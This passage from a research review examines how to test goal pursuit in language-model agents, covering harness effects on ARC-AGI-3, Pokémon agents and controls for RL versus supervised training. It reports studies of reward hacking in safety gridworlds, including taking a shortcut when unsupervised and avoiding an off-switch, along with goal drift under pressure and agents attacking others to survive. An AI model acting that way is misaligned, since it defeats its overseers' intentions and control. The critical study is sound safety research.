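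ARC Prize concluded that the Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the context management its developer designed for it. It decided to report both results and said it was not claiming that Astra was artificial general intelligence.

Newer models have since reached the top of the scale, with ARC Prize's *Results* listing GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, all from November 2026. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, scores may come from either harness, but the results list gives one figure per model without naming the harness. Its 99.95% for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter score, while its 7.78% for the earlier GPT-5.6 comes from the Standard harness.

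Anyone who reads down that column will overestimate how much the models improved. News reports, including one by the technology site TNW, made the same mistake in September. TNW corrected itself in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. In a like-for-like comparison, GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

### One model, three scores

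OpenAI had already tested the effect of the harness on GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

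When OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and used compaction instead of deleting old messages, the score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in making its model look good, and it didn't publish separate scores for the two changes. But the explanation is plausible, because a model that has to work out the game again at every move will waste both actions and text.

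GPT-5.6 Sol scored much higher with a third harness. *ARC-AGI-Arcade*, a scoreboard from the software company Agno, lists it at 96.15% on the same public games in a run labelled "cold". Developers can study these games while they build a harness, so this score is weak evidence of how the system would do on unfamiliar ones. For example, a harness published by the Foundation scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves, without using a model.

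Agno's project also shows how well an agent can perform with stored notes. Bedi (2026) reports in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42% after receiving manuals written by a GPT-5.6 agent. An observer who saw only Gemini's moves might conclude that it had worked out what each game required, when another model had supplied at least some of that knowledge.

### Adding parts in ordinary games

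Comparisons that add one part at a time are more informative. In *lmgame-Bench*, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested models with and without two modules. The perception module gave the model a text description of the board, and the memory module added recent states, recent moves, and written lessons about avoiding failure. The table shows average scores over three runs in Sokoban and 2048, a game of sliding and merging numbered tiles.

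| Model and game | Neither | Memory | Perception | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, Sokoban | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Sokoban | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Sokoban | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o, 2048 | 70.4 | 107.0 | 73.3 | 106.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2048 | 57.8 | 102.5 | 66.3 | 108.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, 2048 | 44.6 | 98.1 | 73.7 | 106.0 |

Perception accounted for most of the difference in Sokoban for o4-mini and Gemini, and memory accounted for most of it in 2048 for the three weaker models. Random play scored 100.4 in 2048, so memory raised these models from well below chance to about chance. This suggests a more modest reading than Hu and colleagues' conclusion that memory is essential for planning over time in the game. Perhaps the models had been repeating moves that no longer shifted any tiles, and a record of recent turns was enough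 to break the loop. Breaking the loop would look like persistence, even though the agent still played no better than a random one.

The lessons in the memory module also came from o3, a stronger OpenAI model, no matter which model was playing. If GPT-4o avoids a mistake after reading o3's advice, the improvement is partly due to o3. A follow-up paper, *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (2025), treats reasoning as a third module that researchers can switch on and off, and reports that the modules' contributions vary by game.

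Pokémon provides longer but less controlled examples. In 2025, separate projects had Claude and Gemini play Pokémon, and viewers compared the two models. *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), the developer's page for one project, asks readers not to make this comparison because the models had different tools and received different information. For instance, Gemini's input included a text map that filled in as it explored.

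The agents' path-finding tools also differed. According to a comment on the post *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, Claude's tool could reach only squares on the screen, so the model still had to work out how to get round large obstacles. Gemini's tool could plan a route halfway across the map. That tool was a second copy of Gemini with its own prompt, which makes it hard to say whether the planning came from the model or the harness. If a tester had blocked a road, Gemini's agent might have found another route while Claude's wandered, even if both models had the goal of reaching the same town.

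The developer also told Gemini that it had to talk to a certain character twice to get a key, because of a bug in the game. If it had not been told this, an agent that went back to a character who had just given it nothing would look remarkably persistent.

Claude finished Pokémon Red after more than a year of attempts with successive models. *On Getting Unstuck* attributes this partly to better tools, such as one for saving screenshots, and partly to gradual improvements in the models' memory and spatial reasoning. Nobody ran every model with every set of tools, so the size of each contribution is unknown.

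### Whose goal is it?

If an agent keeps to its goal after a perturbation only because the harness repeats the goal, the persistence belongs to the model and harness together, not to the model alone. The combined system still pursues the goal, just as someone who buys everything on a shopping list has pursued the goal of buying those things, even if they would have forgotten half of them without the list.

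The main reason to test the model and its harness together is that they act together. A company that deploys an agent with reminders and notes needs to know what that agent will do. OpenAI makes a version of this argument about ARC-AGI-3, pointing out that ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex both retain reasoning and use compaction.

One argument for testing the bare model is that a harness is easy to change. A developer can delete a reminder with one line of code, which also removes any persistence that depended on it. Results that depend heavily on the harness also transfer badly between games. In one game reported in *ARC-AGI-3*, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1%, but in another the model scored 0.0% with or without it. The ARC Prize Foundation argues that scores from specially built harnesses partly measure the intelligence of the people who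 built them.

However, a language model can't play without some harness, and a minimal one may underestimate the model's ability to hold on to a goal. OpenAI trained its models to use their earlier reasoning, so a harness that deletes it takes away something they normally have. The Foundation's human testers had no notepads either, but they could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier.

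Where a goal came from, what maintained it and what found a way to reach it are separate questions. In the path-finder example, the model may choose the exit while the tool supplies the route. But the model can also write the tool itself. ARC Prize tested Astra in another harness, PRO-LONG, which let the model run its own code, and Astra wrote a maze solver for a maze-like game. It would be odd to credit the solver's route entirely to the harness, although Astra could not have used the solver without the harness. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

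### Taking the harness apart

The most direct control is to remove one part of the harness at a time and repeat the perturbation. The tester needs to measure how each part affects the drop in score after the change, as well as the score itself. Suppose an agent with notes wins 90% of games in the original maze and 60% after the tester blocks a corridor, while the same agent without notes wins 70% and 65%. The notes improve its play in the original maze, but they account for 25 of the 30 percentage points the agent loses after the change, probably because they are out of date.

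Parts of the harness can also substitute for each other. If both a reminder and the stored notes contain the goal, removing either one alone will seem to make no difference, so a tester should also remove both together. Testing every combination of five parts would take 32 versions of the harness, so it makes sense to start with the parts that could plausibly produce the result.

A tester can check whether the agent retains a goal by stating it once, in the first message rather than in the system prompt, and letting the game run for a long time. Suppose that after 200 moves, a model that retains the goal would still head for the exit with probability 0.8, and one that soon loses track of it would do so with probability 0.2. Seeing the agent head for the exit would then favour retention by 4 to 1. If the harness restates the goal on every turn, both models might head for the exit with probability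 0.8, and the tester could not use this behaviour to tell them apart.

However, if the harness deletes the first message when the conversation gets long, the model can't be expected to know the goal. Compaction, which replaces the conversation with a shortened version, is a subtler problem because that version may restate the goal. If the shortened version is readable text, the tester can check whether it includes the goal and whether the model or another program wrote that part.

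To account for retries and filters, it is enough to record the model's first proposal at every step and score it separately from the move the harness finally played. Replacing only the model with a program that chooses at random shows how much the harness can achieve by itself. If the random program also gets past the blocked corridor, the agent's success is poor evidence of goal pursuit by either the model or the combined system.

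Finally, a tester can report results from several harnesses, as ARC Prize decided to do, and name the harness beside every score. At least one harness should be minimal, and at least one should resemble those people use with the model. The tester should choose the harnesses before seeing the results and try them on games the harness developers have not seen. The Duke researchers built their harness around three public games. Reporting only its near-perfect score on another game would have been misleading, but ARC Prize also reported the score of zero.

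## What do agents pursue when goal cues are vague or conflict?

Removing parts of a harness can show whether a model keeps its goal without help, but not which goal it has if every plausible goal leads to the same moves. In most mazes, for example, an agent pursuing the exit and one attracted to the letter G end up on the same square. A tester can tell them apart by putting the exit and the letter on different squares.

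If the exit is on the right and a useless key is on the left, even the agent's first step is evidence of which one it is pursuing. If it walks straight to the key, it has shown that it can reach a target, so inability is a less likely explanation for missing the exit. The same was true of the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin.

A goal cue is anything that suggests what an agent should aim for, such as an instruction, a score or an object on the floor. Four situations are easy to confuse, because in each of them the agent may do something that nobody asked for:

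| Situation | Example | What the agent's choice can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Missing goal | A grid and four possible moves, with no instruction | What it does when nobody gives it an aim |
| Vague goal | ARC-AGI-3, where the prompt asks the agent to win but not how | How it interprets the instruction |
| Useless but suggestive object | A key in a grid without doors | Whether a familiar cue draws it away from a stated goal |
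| Score that conflicts with the instruction | An agent told to complete laps earns more by circling one tile | Which of the two it follows |

### A key with no door

Arghal and colleagues first gave GPT-OSS-20B a grid where a locked door blocked the way, so it needed a key, and it succeeded in every run. After they removed the door, which made the key useless, the agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs. However, it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key.

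The 75% figure is hard to interpret because the paper gives no baseline. If the exit is ahead of the agent and the key is behind it, every step away from the exit is also a step towards the key. A program that made the same number of mistakes at random in the same grid would show how much of the figure comes from the layout. Non-optimal moves were also rare, since 97.2% of moves were optimal on average.

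In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one of them contained a useless key. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of these runs, compared with 75.5% of matching runs on the same grid without the key. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the key lowered the agent's success rate.

The data don't support that conclusion. The percentages fit 98 pairs of runs, with 70 successes against 74. If one treats the two groups as independent, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about half the time. A paired test counts only the pairs in which one run succeeded and the other failed, and the paper doesn't report how many there were. Even in the case most favourable to the conclusion, with four such pairs that all went against the key, an exact test gives a p-value of 0.125.

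The preference for the path with the key is more convincing. If each path were equally likely, 66 or more pickups in 98 runs would be very unusual. But the agent might have favoured that path anyway, and the paper doesn't report how often the agent took it without a key. The squares visited in paired runs overlapped by only 65.6% on average, but the model's replies were partly random, so two runs without a key would also have differed, and nobody measured by how much.

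Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt doesn't always override this association. Another possible explanation is the prompt itself. It includes an explanation of how keys and doors work even when the grid has no door, emphasis on having to pick up the key before opening a door, and an update on every turn about whether the agent is carrying the key. An agent that follows its instructions step by step could take these details as a reason to fetch the key.

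The agent could also have taken the key in case there was a hidden door. That would be a poor reason for a detour, because the prompt states that the whole grid is visible and asks for as few steps as possible. But when two paths are equally short, collecting the key adds no steps, so an agent that only wants to reach the exit might still take it. The 17% for detours is therefore better evidence of attraction to a cue than the 67.3% for equally short paths. To find out where the attraction comes from, a tester could delete the passage about doors from the prompt and, in a separate test, call the key a stone.

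### Grids with no instructions

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the AI Safety Gridworlds into text. Leike and colleagues published these nine small tasks in 2017 to study safety problems in game-trained agents. Five of them have both an observed reward, which an agent would normally learn from, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designer intended. The table gives both rewards for two of the four models they tested, across 100 episodes of up to 50 moves.

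| Task | Intended behaviour | What the observed reward allows | GPT-5-mini: observed, hidden | Qwen3-235B-Thinking: observed, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | Avoid a penalised shortcut at all times | Using the shortcut when nobody is watching | 28.1, 13.4 | 25.8, 12.3 |
| Safe Interruptibility | Accept being switched off | Avoiding or disabling the off-switch | −33.4, −17.8 | −1.6, 41.3 |
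| Sokoban | Move a box without getting it stuck | Pushing it anywhere | 41.2, 34.8 | 32.3, 22.8 |
| Boat Race | Complete laps | Stepping on and off one arrow tile | 9.4, 12.7 | 24.1, 48.4 |
| Tomato Watering | Water the plants | Using a bucket that makes them all look watered | 13.3, 3.4 | 7.8, 3.8 |

In the other four tasks, the two rewards are the same. The agent has to avoid water, cope with lava that has moved, deal with helpful or hostile characters, or resist a drink that makes its moves random.

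Çağatan and Zhao conclude that models game the observed reward without any training on these tasks. But the prompts printed in the paper don't show the model any reward. They tell it that it is the letter A, list four moves, and display the grid and up to four recent turns. The researchers deliberately withheld the objective so that models would not recognise the tasks. The experiment therefore tests what models do when they aren't given a goal, and a high observed reward can't show that a model was pursuing a score it never saw.

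The Absent Supervisor results support this reading. All four models preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was present, whereas an agent trying to exploit the score would use it only when the supervisor was away. The models more likely took the shortest route to the goal without knowing they were supposed to avoid the tile.

In Boat Race, GPT-5-mini ended up stepping back and forth between two squares, and its written reasoning mentioned the oscillation. Çağatan and Zhao call this an exploit, but GPT-5-mini's observed reward was well below that of Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps, so GPT-5-mini may just have had no goal to pursue.

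To check whether the missing objective explained the poor performance, the paper tests another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, with an explicit instruction to complete laps. Its hidden reward rose from −9.1 to 22.0, still less than half of the 48.4 that the Thinking version achieved without the instruction. The paper infers that the prompt isn't the main problem. Yet the instruction closed more than half of the gap between the two models, and the rest may reflect a difference in ability. It would have been fairer to compare the models with both given the instruction.

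The same experiment provides some of the best evidence of what models do by default. In the task with water, all four models scored between 43.7 and 46.0, close to the maximum, so they must have walked to the goal square without being asked to. In Safe Interruptibility, Qwen3-235B-Thinking walked onto a tile marked I because it mistook the tile for an item to collect. When the tile shut it down, it concluded that the item "must have been picked up". This counted as accepting interruption under the hidden reward, but Çağatan and Zhao point out that the model had only misread the tile.

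### Training on the observed reward

The researchers then trained four smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, to maximise the observed reward. The training algorithm compares several attempts from the same start and reinforces the better ones. In Absent Supervisor, two of three training runs of the 7-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden reward of about 10. The 14-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25, although the researchers stopped that run early to save money.

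Training thus opened a gap of about 15 points between the training reward and the hidden reward, which reflects what the designer intended. But it also raised the hidden reward, from −56 for the smaller model and −62.5 for the larger one, which conflicts with the paper's claim that training fails to improve hidden performance. The models learned to reach the goal, which increases both rewards, but learned nothing about the tile that only the hidden reward always penalises.

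In Boat Race, the trained models stepped back and forth over one arrow, for an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0. They probably found this loop first and never tried anything better, which is also Çağatan and Zhao's explanation. A preference for points over laps would not explain the loop, because Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned an observed reward of 24 by completing laps. In Absent Supervisor, the models still settled on the shortcut when prompts encouraged exploration.

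To create a real conflict between score and instruction, the tester would have to tell the agent to complete laps, show it a running score, and award clearly more points for circling one arrow. The agent would then be following the score if it circled the arrow and the instruction if it completed laps, and the tester could measure how many points it gave up by completing them.

### An assigned goal under pressure

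Research on goal drift tests agents whose instructions conflict with other cues. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, the agent manages a simulated share portfolio, which isn't a game in the usual sense. Some companies are profitable but have high emissions, and the others have low emissions but low profits, so the agent has to choose between the two aims. It is instructed to pursue one of them and then sees news articles and emails that favour the other. None of these messages tells it to change its goal.

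Drift is the fall in the share of the available budget that the agent invests in line with its assigned goal:

$$\mathrm{GD}=\max(0,\ \phi_{\text{base}}-\phi_{\text{pressure}})$$

Here $\phi_{\text{base}}$ is that share in a run without pressure, and $\phi_{\text{pressure}}$ is the share in a run with it. If the agent puts 80% of the budget into suitable stocks without pressure and 60% with it, its drift is 0.2.

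The 2025 study used four models from 2024. When the prompt simply stated the goal of maximising profit, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. When the goal was to minimise emissions and the pressure favoured profit, it ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. The researchers could not tell whether the models leaned towards low emissions or the messages favouring low emissions were more persuasive.

A second prompt added that profit was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should ignore emissions completely. This greatly reduced drift in every model, which suggests that the plain prompt had left the goal vague. A fund manager whose investors keep writing about the climate might reasonably conclude that they want more than profit, and an agent that shifts its investments may be making the same inference. Two other results fit this explanation. The more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted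 by more than 0.9 under the plain profit prompt, while the weaker two drifted by 0.5 to 0.6. Messages that described how the agent could help people, such as members of a pension fund, also worked better than blunt demands.

Even with the clearer prompt, agents drifted somewhat when they had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, even after 64 rounds and about 90,000 tokens, but in the hardest condition it often failed to sell the wrong shares it already held. When the researchers cleared the conversation after the temporary phase and left the portfolio unchanged, longer phases stopped increasing drift. The agents' difficulty therefore came from the record of pursuing profit in their conversation rather than from the size of the portfolio.

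The newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift* (March 2026) largely withstood the same pressure. But their prompt was even more explicit than the clearer prompt in the first study, so the results aren't directly comparable with the high figures for the 2024 models.

In the newer paper's most useful experiment for detecting goal pursuit, an agent pursued profit for 15 rounds. The researchers then rewrote the system prompt to ask for lower emissions and left the rest of the conversation unchanged. The GPT and Gemini models reliably switched goals. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit, while Claude with extended reasoning usually switched.

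Recall of a fixed strategy is a poor explanation for the models that switched, because they bought the opposite shares in the same market. The models that carried on as before are harder to judge. They may not have noticed the new instruction, since nothing in the conversation announced it, or they may have treated 15 rounds of consistent behaviour as better evidence of what the user wanted. Announcing the change in a message would help distinguish these explanations.

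In another test, the system prompt asked for profit and the first user message asked for lower emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in all ten runs, and the Gemini models nearly always followed the user. This shows whose instructions each model prioritizes, but not that one model cares about profit and another about the climate.

### Does survival become a goal?

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed agents on a 30×30 grid with a prompt that described the world and the possible actions but gave no goal. Agents spent energy to move, gathered more from their surroundings and died when it ran out. They could also reproduce, share energy, or kill another agent and take its energy. The agents looked for energy even without a stated goal, and in a version that allowed it, GPT-4o mini agents reproduced until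 the population was growing exponentially.

In a harsher test, two neighbouring agents each had 20 units of energy and could find no more. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, while Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and shared energy in 83.3%. GPT-4.1 neither attacked nor shared. When the prompt described the situation as a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared in every trial.

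All these percentages are multiples of one sixth, so there were probably only six trials per condition. In that case, GPT-4o's attacks would have fallen from five to one. That drop has a p-value of about 0.08, so it is suggestive at best. If it is real, it counts against a fixed drive to survive, because the label changed nothing about who would live. But an agent that cared about its survival might still care less about dying in a game.

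Masumori and Ikegami also told agents to fetch a treasure. GPT-4o always complied when the route was safe, but in only 33.3% of trials when the route led through lethal poison. They describe this as putting survival before the task. However, three models that always entered the poison averaged only 6.7 in progress, compared with 12.7 to 14.0 on the safe route, so the poison probably killed them on the way. An agent pursuing only the treasure would therefore also have had little reason to enter. Separating the two aims would require poison that kills the agent only after it has delivered the treasure.

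### A default objective, a convention or a guess?

An agent that repeatedly makes the same choice without a stated goal may have a default objective, an outcome it tends to pursue unless someone gives it another. It could also be following a convention of games, such as collecting keys or staying alive, or guessing what the user wants, which is sensible for an assistant when a request is incomplete. Repeated choices alone can't show which explanation is right, because all three can produce them.

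The agents that walked to the goal square without instructions may have taken the letter G as a cue. G is a common mark for a goal in grid puzzles, and someone who shows a model a grid with a G in it probably wants it to go there. A tester could replace the G with a neutral mark and tell the agent only that entering the square ends the episode. If the agent no longer goes there, the letter was the main reason it went before. If it still does, it may tend to finish whatever it starts.

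The next step would be to mention the user's purpose without giving an order, for example by saying that the user is checking whether every part of the map displays correctly. An agent that was guessing should then explore the map before ending the episode, while one with a strong default objective would still head for the square. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's prompt had the opposite weakness, since its hints about costs made it impossible to tell whether agents that saved steps were pursuing an aim of their own.

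Making the preferred outcome harder to reach would show how strong the preference is. When two paths are equally long, picking up a key on one of them takes no extra steps and could reflect a very slight bias. If an agent with no instructions still fetched the key when that took ten extra steps, and did so under different names and descriptions, a default objective would be a more plausible explanation. Even then, that objective might be general, such as doing what users usually want. A model trained to be helpful could easily have acquired that aim, and in most games it would lead to the same moves as wanting to win.

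## Does reinforcement learning change how models respond?

A model could acquire an aim in training, such as being helpful. Some kinds of training might also make a model more goal-directed in general, so that it keeps pursuing whatever goal it has when the usual way of reaching it fails. Reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate because it rewards results.

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and the training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, compare the two objectives, which amount to

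$$\text{minimise}\ \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)}\left[-\log \pi(y^*\mid x)\right]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{maximise}\ \ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's policy, $x$ the prompt, $y^*$ the example answer, $y$ an answer the model generates and $r$ the reward. The first objective gives credit only for matching the example, while the second gives credit for any answer that earns the reward. A model trained on the second objective might therefore learn to choose actions for their outcomes, and adapt better when a tester blocks a familiar route.

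Alternatively, reinforcement learning could raise scores in an altered game by adding skill or encouraging longer reasoning, without changing what the model pursues. The Atari and CoinRun agents learned entirely from reward, and their results are also a reason not to expect reinforcement learning to reliably produce goal pursuit. Training reinforces a routine that always earns the reward as strongly as it would a plan aimed at the outcome.

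### What a fair comparison needs

A tester should run one base model on the same original and altered games before and after reinforcement learning. The tester should also train another copy to imitate good solutions to the same games. This supervised control shows how much of any improvement comes from practice rather than from rewarding results.

Reasoning length is harder to match. Comparing only runs of similar length would mislead, because a model that usually answers briefly may write at length only when it is stuck. The tester would then compare that model's hardest games with another model's ordinary ones. A better method is to give every copy the same series of token limits and compare the results at each limit.

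Chat models that researchers label "non-reasoning" are usually poor controls for studying the effects of reinforcement learning, because most have had some too, often with a reward based on which answers people prefer. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, note that reinforcement learning is widely used to train language models. A reasoning model is one trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write out long reasoning before it answers. The difference between it and a chat model is therefore mostly in the kind and amount of reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) raises a similar problem with experiments that start from models already trained to follow instructions.

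A brief search found no 2026 study that applied all these controls to a perturbed game. Each available experiment applies some of them.

### Training on original and altered tasks

Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 8,000 terminal tasks using either GRPO or another training method, ECHO. GRPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several attempts at a task and reinforces the better ones. They then tested the models on AGNI's pairs of original and altered tasks without telling them about the changes. The last column of the table shows success on the altered tasks divided by success on the originals.

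| Training | Original | Altered | Gap (points) | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 | 20% |
| GRPO, ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 | 20% |
| ECHO, ordinary tasks | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 | 38% |
| GRPO, half the tasks altered | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 | 49% |
| GRPO, the same tasks in original and altered form | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 | 49% |

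Ordinary GRPO training multiplied both success rates by about 1.6, as would be expected if it had only made the model more skilful. The gap between them grew in percentage points, but a model that rarely succeeds can lose only a few points. ECHO, by contrast, helped the model keep a larger share of its success.

Including altered tasks in GRPO training made a bigger difference. With the same algorithm and number of training tasks, success on new altered tasks more than doubled, while success on the original tasks hardly changed. Moving the coin in a few training levels had a similar effect in CoinRun. In both cases, rewarding the outcome was not enough until training also included tasks where the usual way of reaching it did not reliably work.

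Singh and colleagues also asked the model to label every action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. This raised success on altered tasks from 29.5% to 32.6% without further training, and to 37.9% when the model trained with the labels. But a model can learn to show more signs of adapting without adapting much better. When the researchers rewarded certain patterns of labels, the model changed how often it used each one, but the best of three such schemes reached only 38.8% success and the worst fell to 25.1%.

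Reasoning effort can have a large effect even when the weights stay the same. GPT-5.4-mini succeeded on 41.5% of altered tasks at low effort and 61.9% at high effort, a gain about five times as large as Qwen3-8B's gain from ordinary GRPO training. But more reasoning doesn't always help: Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort, with 74.7%, and fell to 70.8% at high effort.

The training and effort experiments vary training and reasoning, respectively, but there is no supervised control. They also provide little evidence about goals, because AGNI's altered tasks keep the original goal.

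### Imitation and reward compared

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, do include a supervised control. They gave one model, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, some supervised training, then continued with either more supervised training or reinforcement learning. In one task, the model had to combine the values of four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In another, it had to follow directions through a city, and the test replaced compass points with "left" and "right". The prompt stated the new rules, so the changes were announced.

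In the text version of the card game, reinforcement learning raised the success rate under the new values from 11.5% to 15.0%, while supervised training lowered it to 3.4%. In the text version of the navigation task, reinforcement learning raised the share of correct steps from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised training lowered it to 1.3%.

These results fit the hypothesis that training on outcomes makes a model act more for outcomes. But most of the difference between the two models arises because the supervised model got worse. Its decline accounts for 8.1 of the 11.6 points in the card game and 79.5 of the 90.5 points in navigation. The main open question is therefore why training by imitation lowered the supervised model's scores so much.

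Lin and colleagues found a likely reason using Sokoban and the same card game. In Sokoban, they always called the moves up, down, left and right during training, then gave them new names in the test, such as the numbers 1 to 4. Qwen2.5-7B, trained to imitate moves without any reasoning, solved 98% of levels with the usual names and none with the new ones. When the prompt announced the new names but the game accepted only the old ones, the model solved 93% of levels. It could still play Sokoban, but it was ignoring the move names in the prompt, which had never changed in training.

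The table gives this model's success rates after different kinds of training. "Varied names" means the names of the moves changed from one training example to the next.

| Training | Usual names | Letters | Numbers | Random symbols | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of moves | 98% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 19% |
| Imitation of moves, varied names | 91% | 92% | 89% | 84% | 9% |
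| Imitation of reasoning and moves | 100% | 73% | 80% | 22% | 28% |
| Imitation of reasoning and moves, varied names | 100% | 97% | 98% | 100% | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 76% | 69% | 55% | 10% |

Varying the names was enough to make the imitating model follow new names. Its example moves came from a search program, so this improvement did not come from reinforcement learning on Sokoban. The reasoning examples are a less clean control because they came from a copy of Qwen3-8B that Lin and colleagues had first trained with reinforcement learning on the same tasks.

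The fairest comparison is between the model trained with reinforcement learning and the one trained to imitate reasoning under fixed names, since both reason before they move and neither saw other names in training. The reinforcement learning model did about as well as the imitation model with letters, worse with numbers and better with random symbols, so it had no consistent advantage.

The Sokoban result is also problematic as evidence about training on outcomes because, according to the paper's appendix, the model earned the full reward for choosing the same move as an expert, not for getting the box onto its target. The card game did reward reaching 24. When all face cards counted as 5, Qwen solved 90% of hands after imitating reasoning and 80% after reinforcement learning. When they counted as 7, it solved 90% and 87%. These figures are all probably somewhat inflated, because Lin and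 colleagues chose which version of each model to report by its average score on these tests.

Training by imitation may also change a model more than reinforcement learning does. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compared internal features and found that supervised training quickly added highly specialised ones, while reinforcement learning largely preserved the base model's representations. A model that stays closer to its base should keep more of its ability to understand unfamiliar instructions. This could explain why the reinforcement-trained model did better in the experiments by Chu and colleagues, even if both models pursued the same thing.

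### Does the effect carry over to other environments?

Reinforcement learning in one environment does not always improve a model's performance in others, though one might expect it to if the training made the model more goal-directed in general. Xi and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models in one of five environments at a time and tested them in all five. After training in BabyAI, a grid world, the 3-billion-parameter model's BabyAI score rose from 61.8 to 86.6, but its average gain in the other four environments was only 1.4 points. After the same training, the 7-billion-parameter model's online shopping score fell from 28.6 to 10.3.

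This is weak evidence against a general effect, because the environments require different knowledge and accept different commands. An agent could pursue its goal more persistently but be unable to operate the shop.

Another result from the same experiments is evidence that longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the better scores. When the smaller model was trained on the easier BabyAI tasks, it succeeded more often while its runs shortened from 10.76 turns to 4.19 and from about 625 tokens to 161. Xi and colleagues call its exploration more "goal-directed", but an agent that had learned efficient habits for this kind of grid would also take fewer turns. Without a supervised control, we can't tell whether reward was needed to produce those habits.

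### Stronger chess players

In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on conversations about chess, then on games, and finally with GRPO. At each stage, they measured how often the model chose one of the three best moves according to the chess engine Stockfish.

| Measure | Qwen3-8B | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from complete games | 1335 | 1612 | 1776 |
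| Top-three moves, with legal moves listed | 13.4% | 23.4% | 40.2% |
| Top-three moves, without the list | 2.1% | 13.3% | 20.2% |
| Legal moves, without the list | 9.8% | 66.3% | 87.6% |

A program that chose legal moves at random had a rating of 1524 and made a top-three move 14.8% of the time. The last two ratings in the table have overlapping margins of error, so the results on the 1,000 test positions are better evidence that the final stage helped.

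The reward in that stage came from Stockfish's analysis of the model's moves, so the model learned to choose moves the engine rates highly. It could do this without representing checkmate as something to aim for. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model still depends on memorisation, because it plays much worse without the list of legal moves. They tested it only under normal rules, on positions from games between models. Positions with randomly placed pieces, like those in the chess memorisation study, would be a harder test of skill but still wouldn't show whether the model pursues goals.

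This experiment varies the training on one base model, but the reinforcement learning followed supervised training, and no copy was given more supervised training instead for comparison. The model could also choose whether to reason before moving, so its reasoning may have changed along with its training.

The contrast is much larger when different models play. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had 15 reasoning models and 29 non-reasoning models each play 30 games against an opponent that moved at random. A model lost if it kept giving invalid commands or took ten turns without making a move. These failures to follow instructions ended 71.9% of the non-reasoning models' games and 24.4% of the reasoning models' games. The non-reasoning models won 0.7% of their games, and the reasoning models won 45.4%.

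Failure to follow instructions explains only part of the difference in wins. Without the games that ended that way, the non-reasoning models still won only about 2.5%, compared with 60% for the reasoning models. Most of the non-reasoning models' remaining games were draws. Qwen2.5-Max drew 96.7% of its games, which lasted on average almost to the limit of 100 moves per side. A model that was trying to win could still draw this often, because forcing checkmate takes planning, even against a random opponent. In a closer look at a few models, GPT-4.1-mini blundered on 31.3% of its moves, compared with 4.2% for the reasoning model o4-mini at medium effort.

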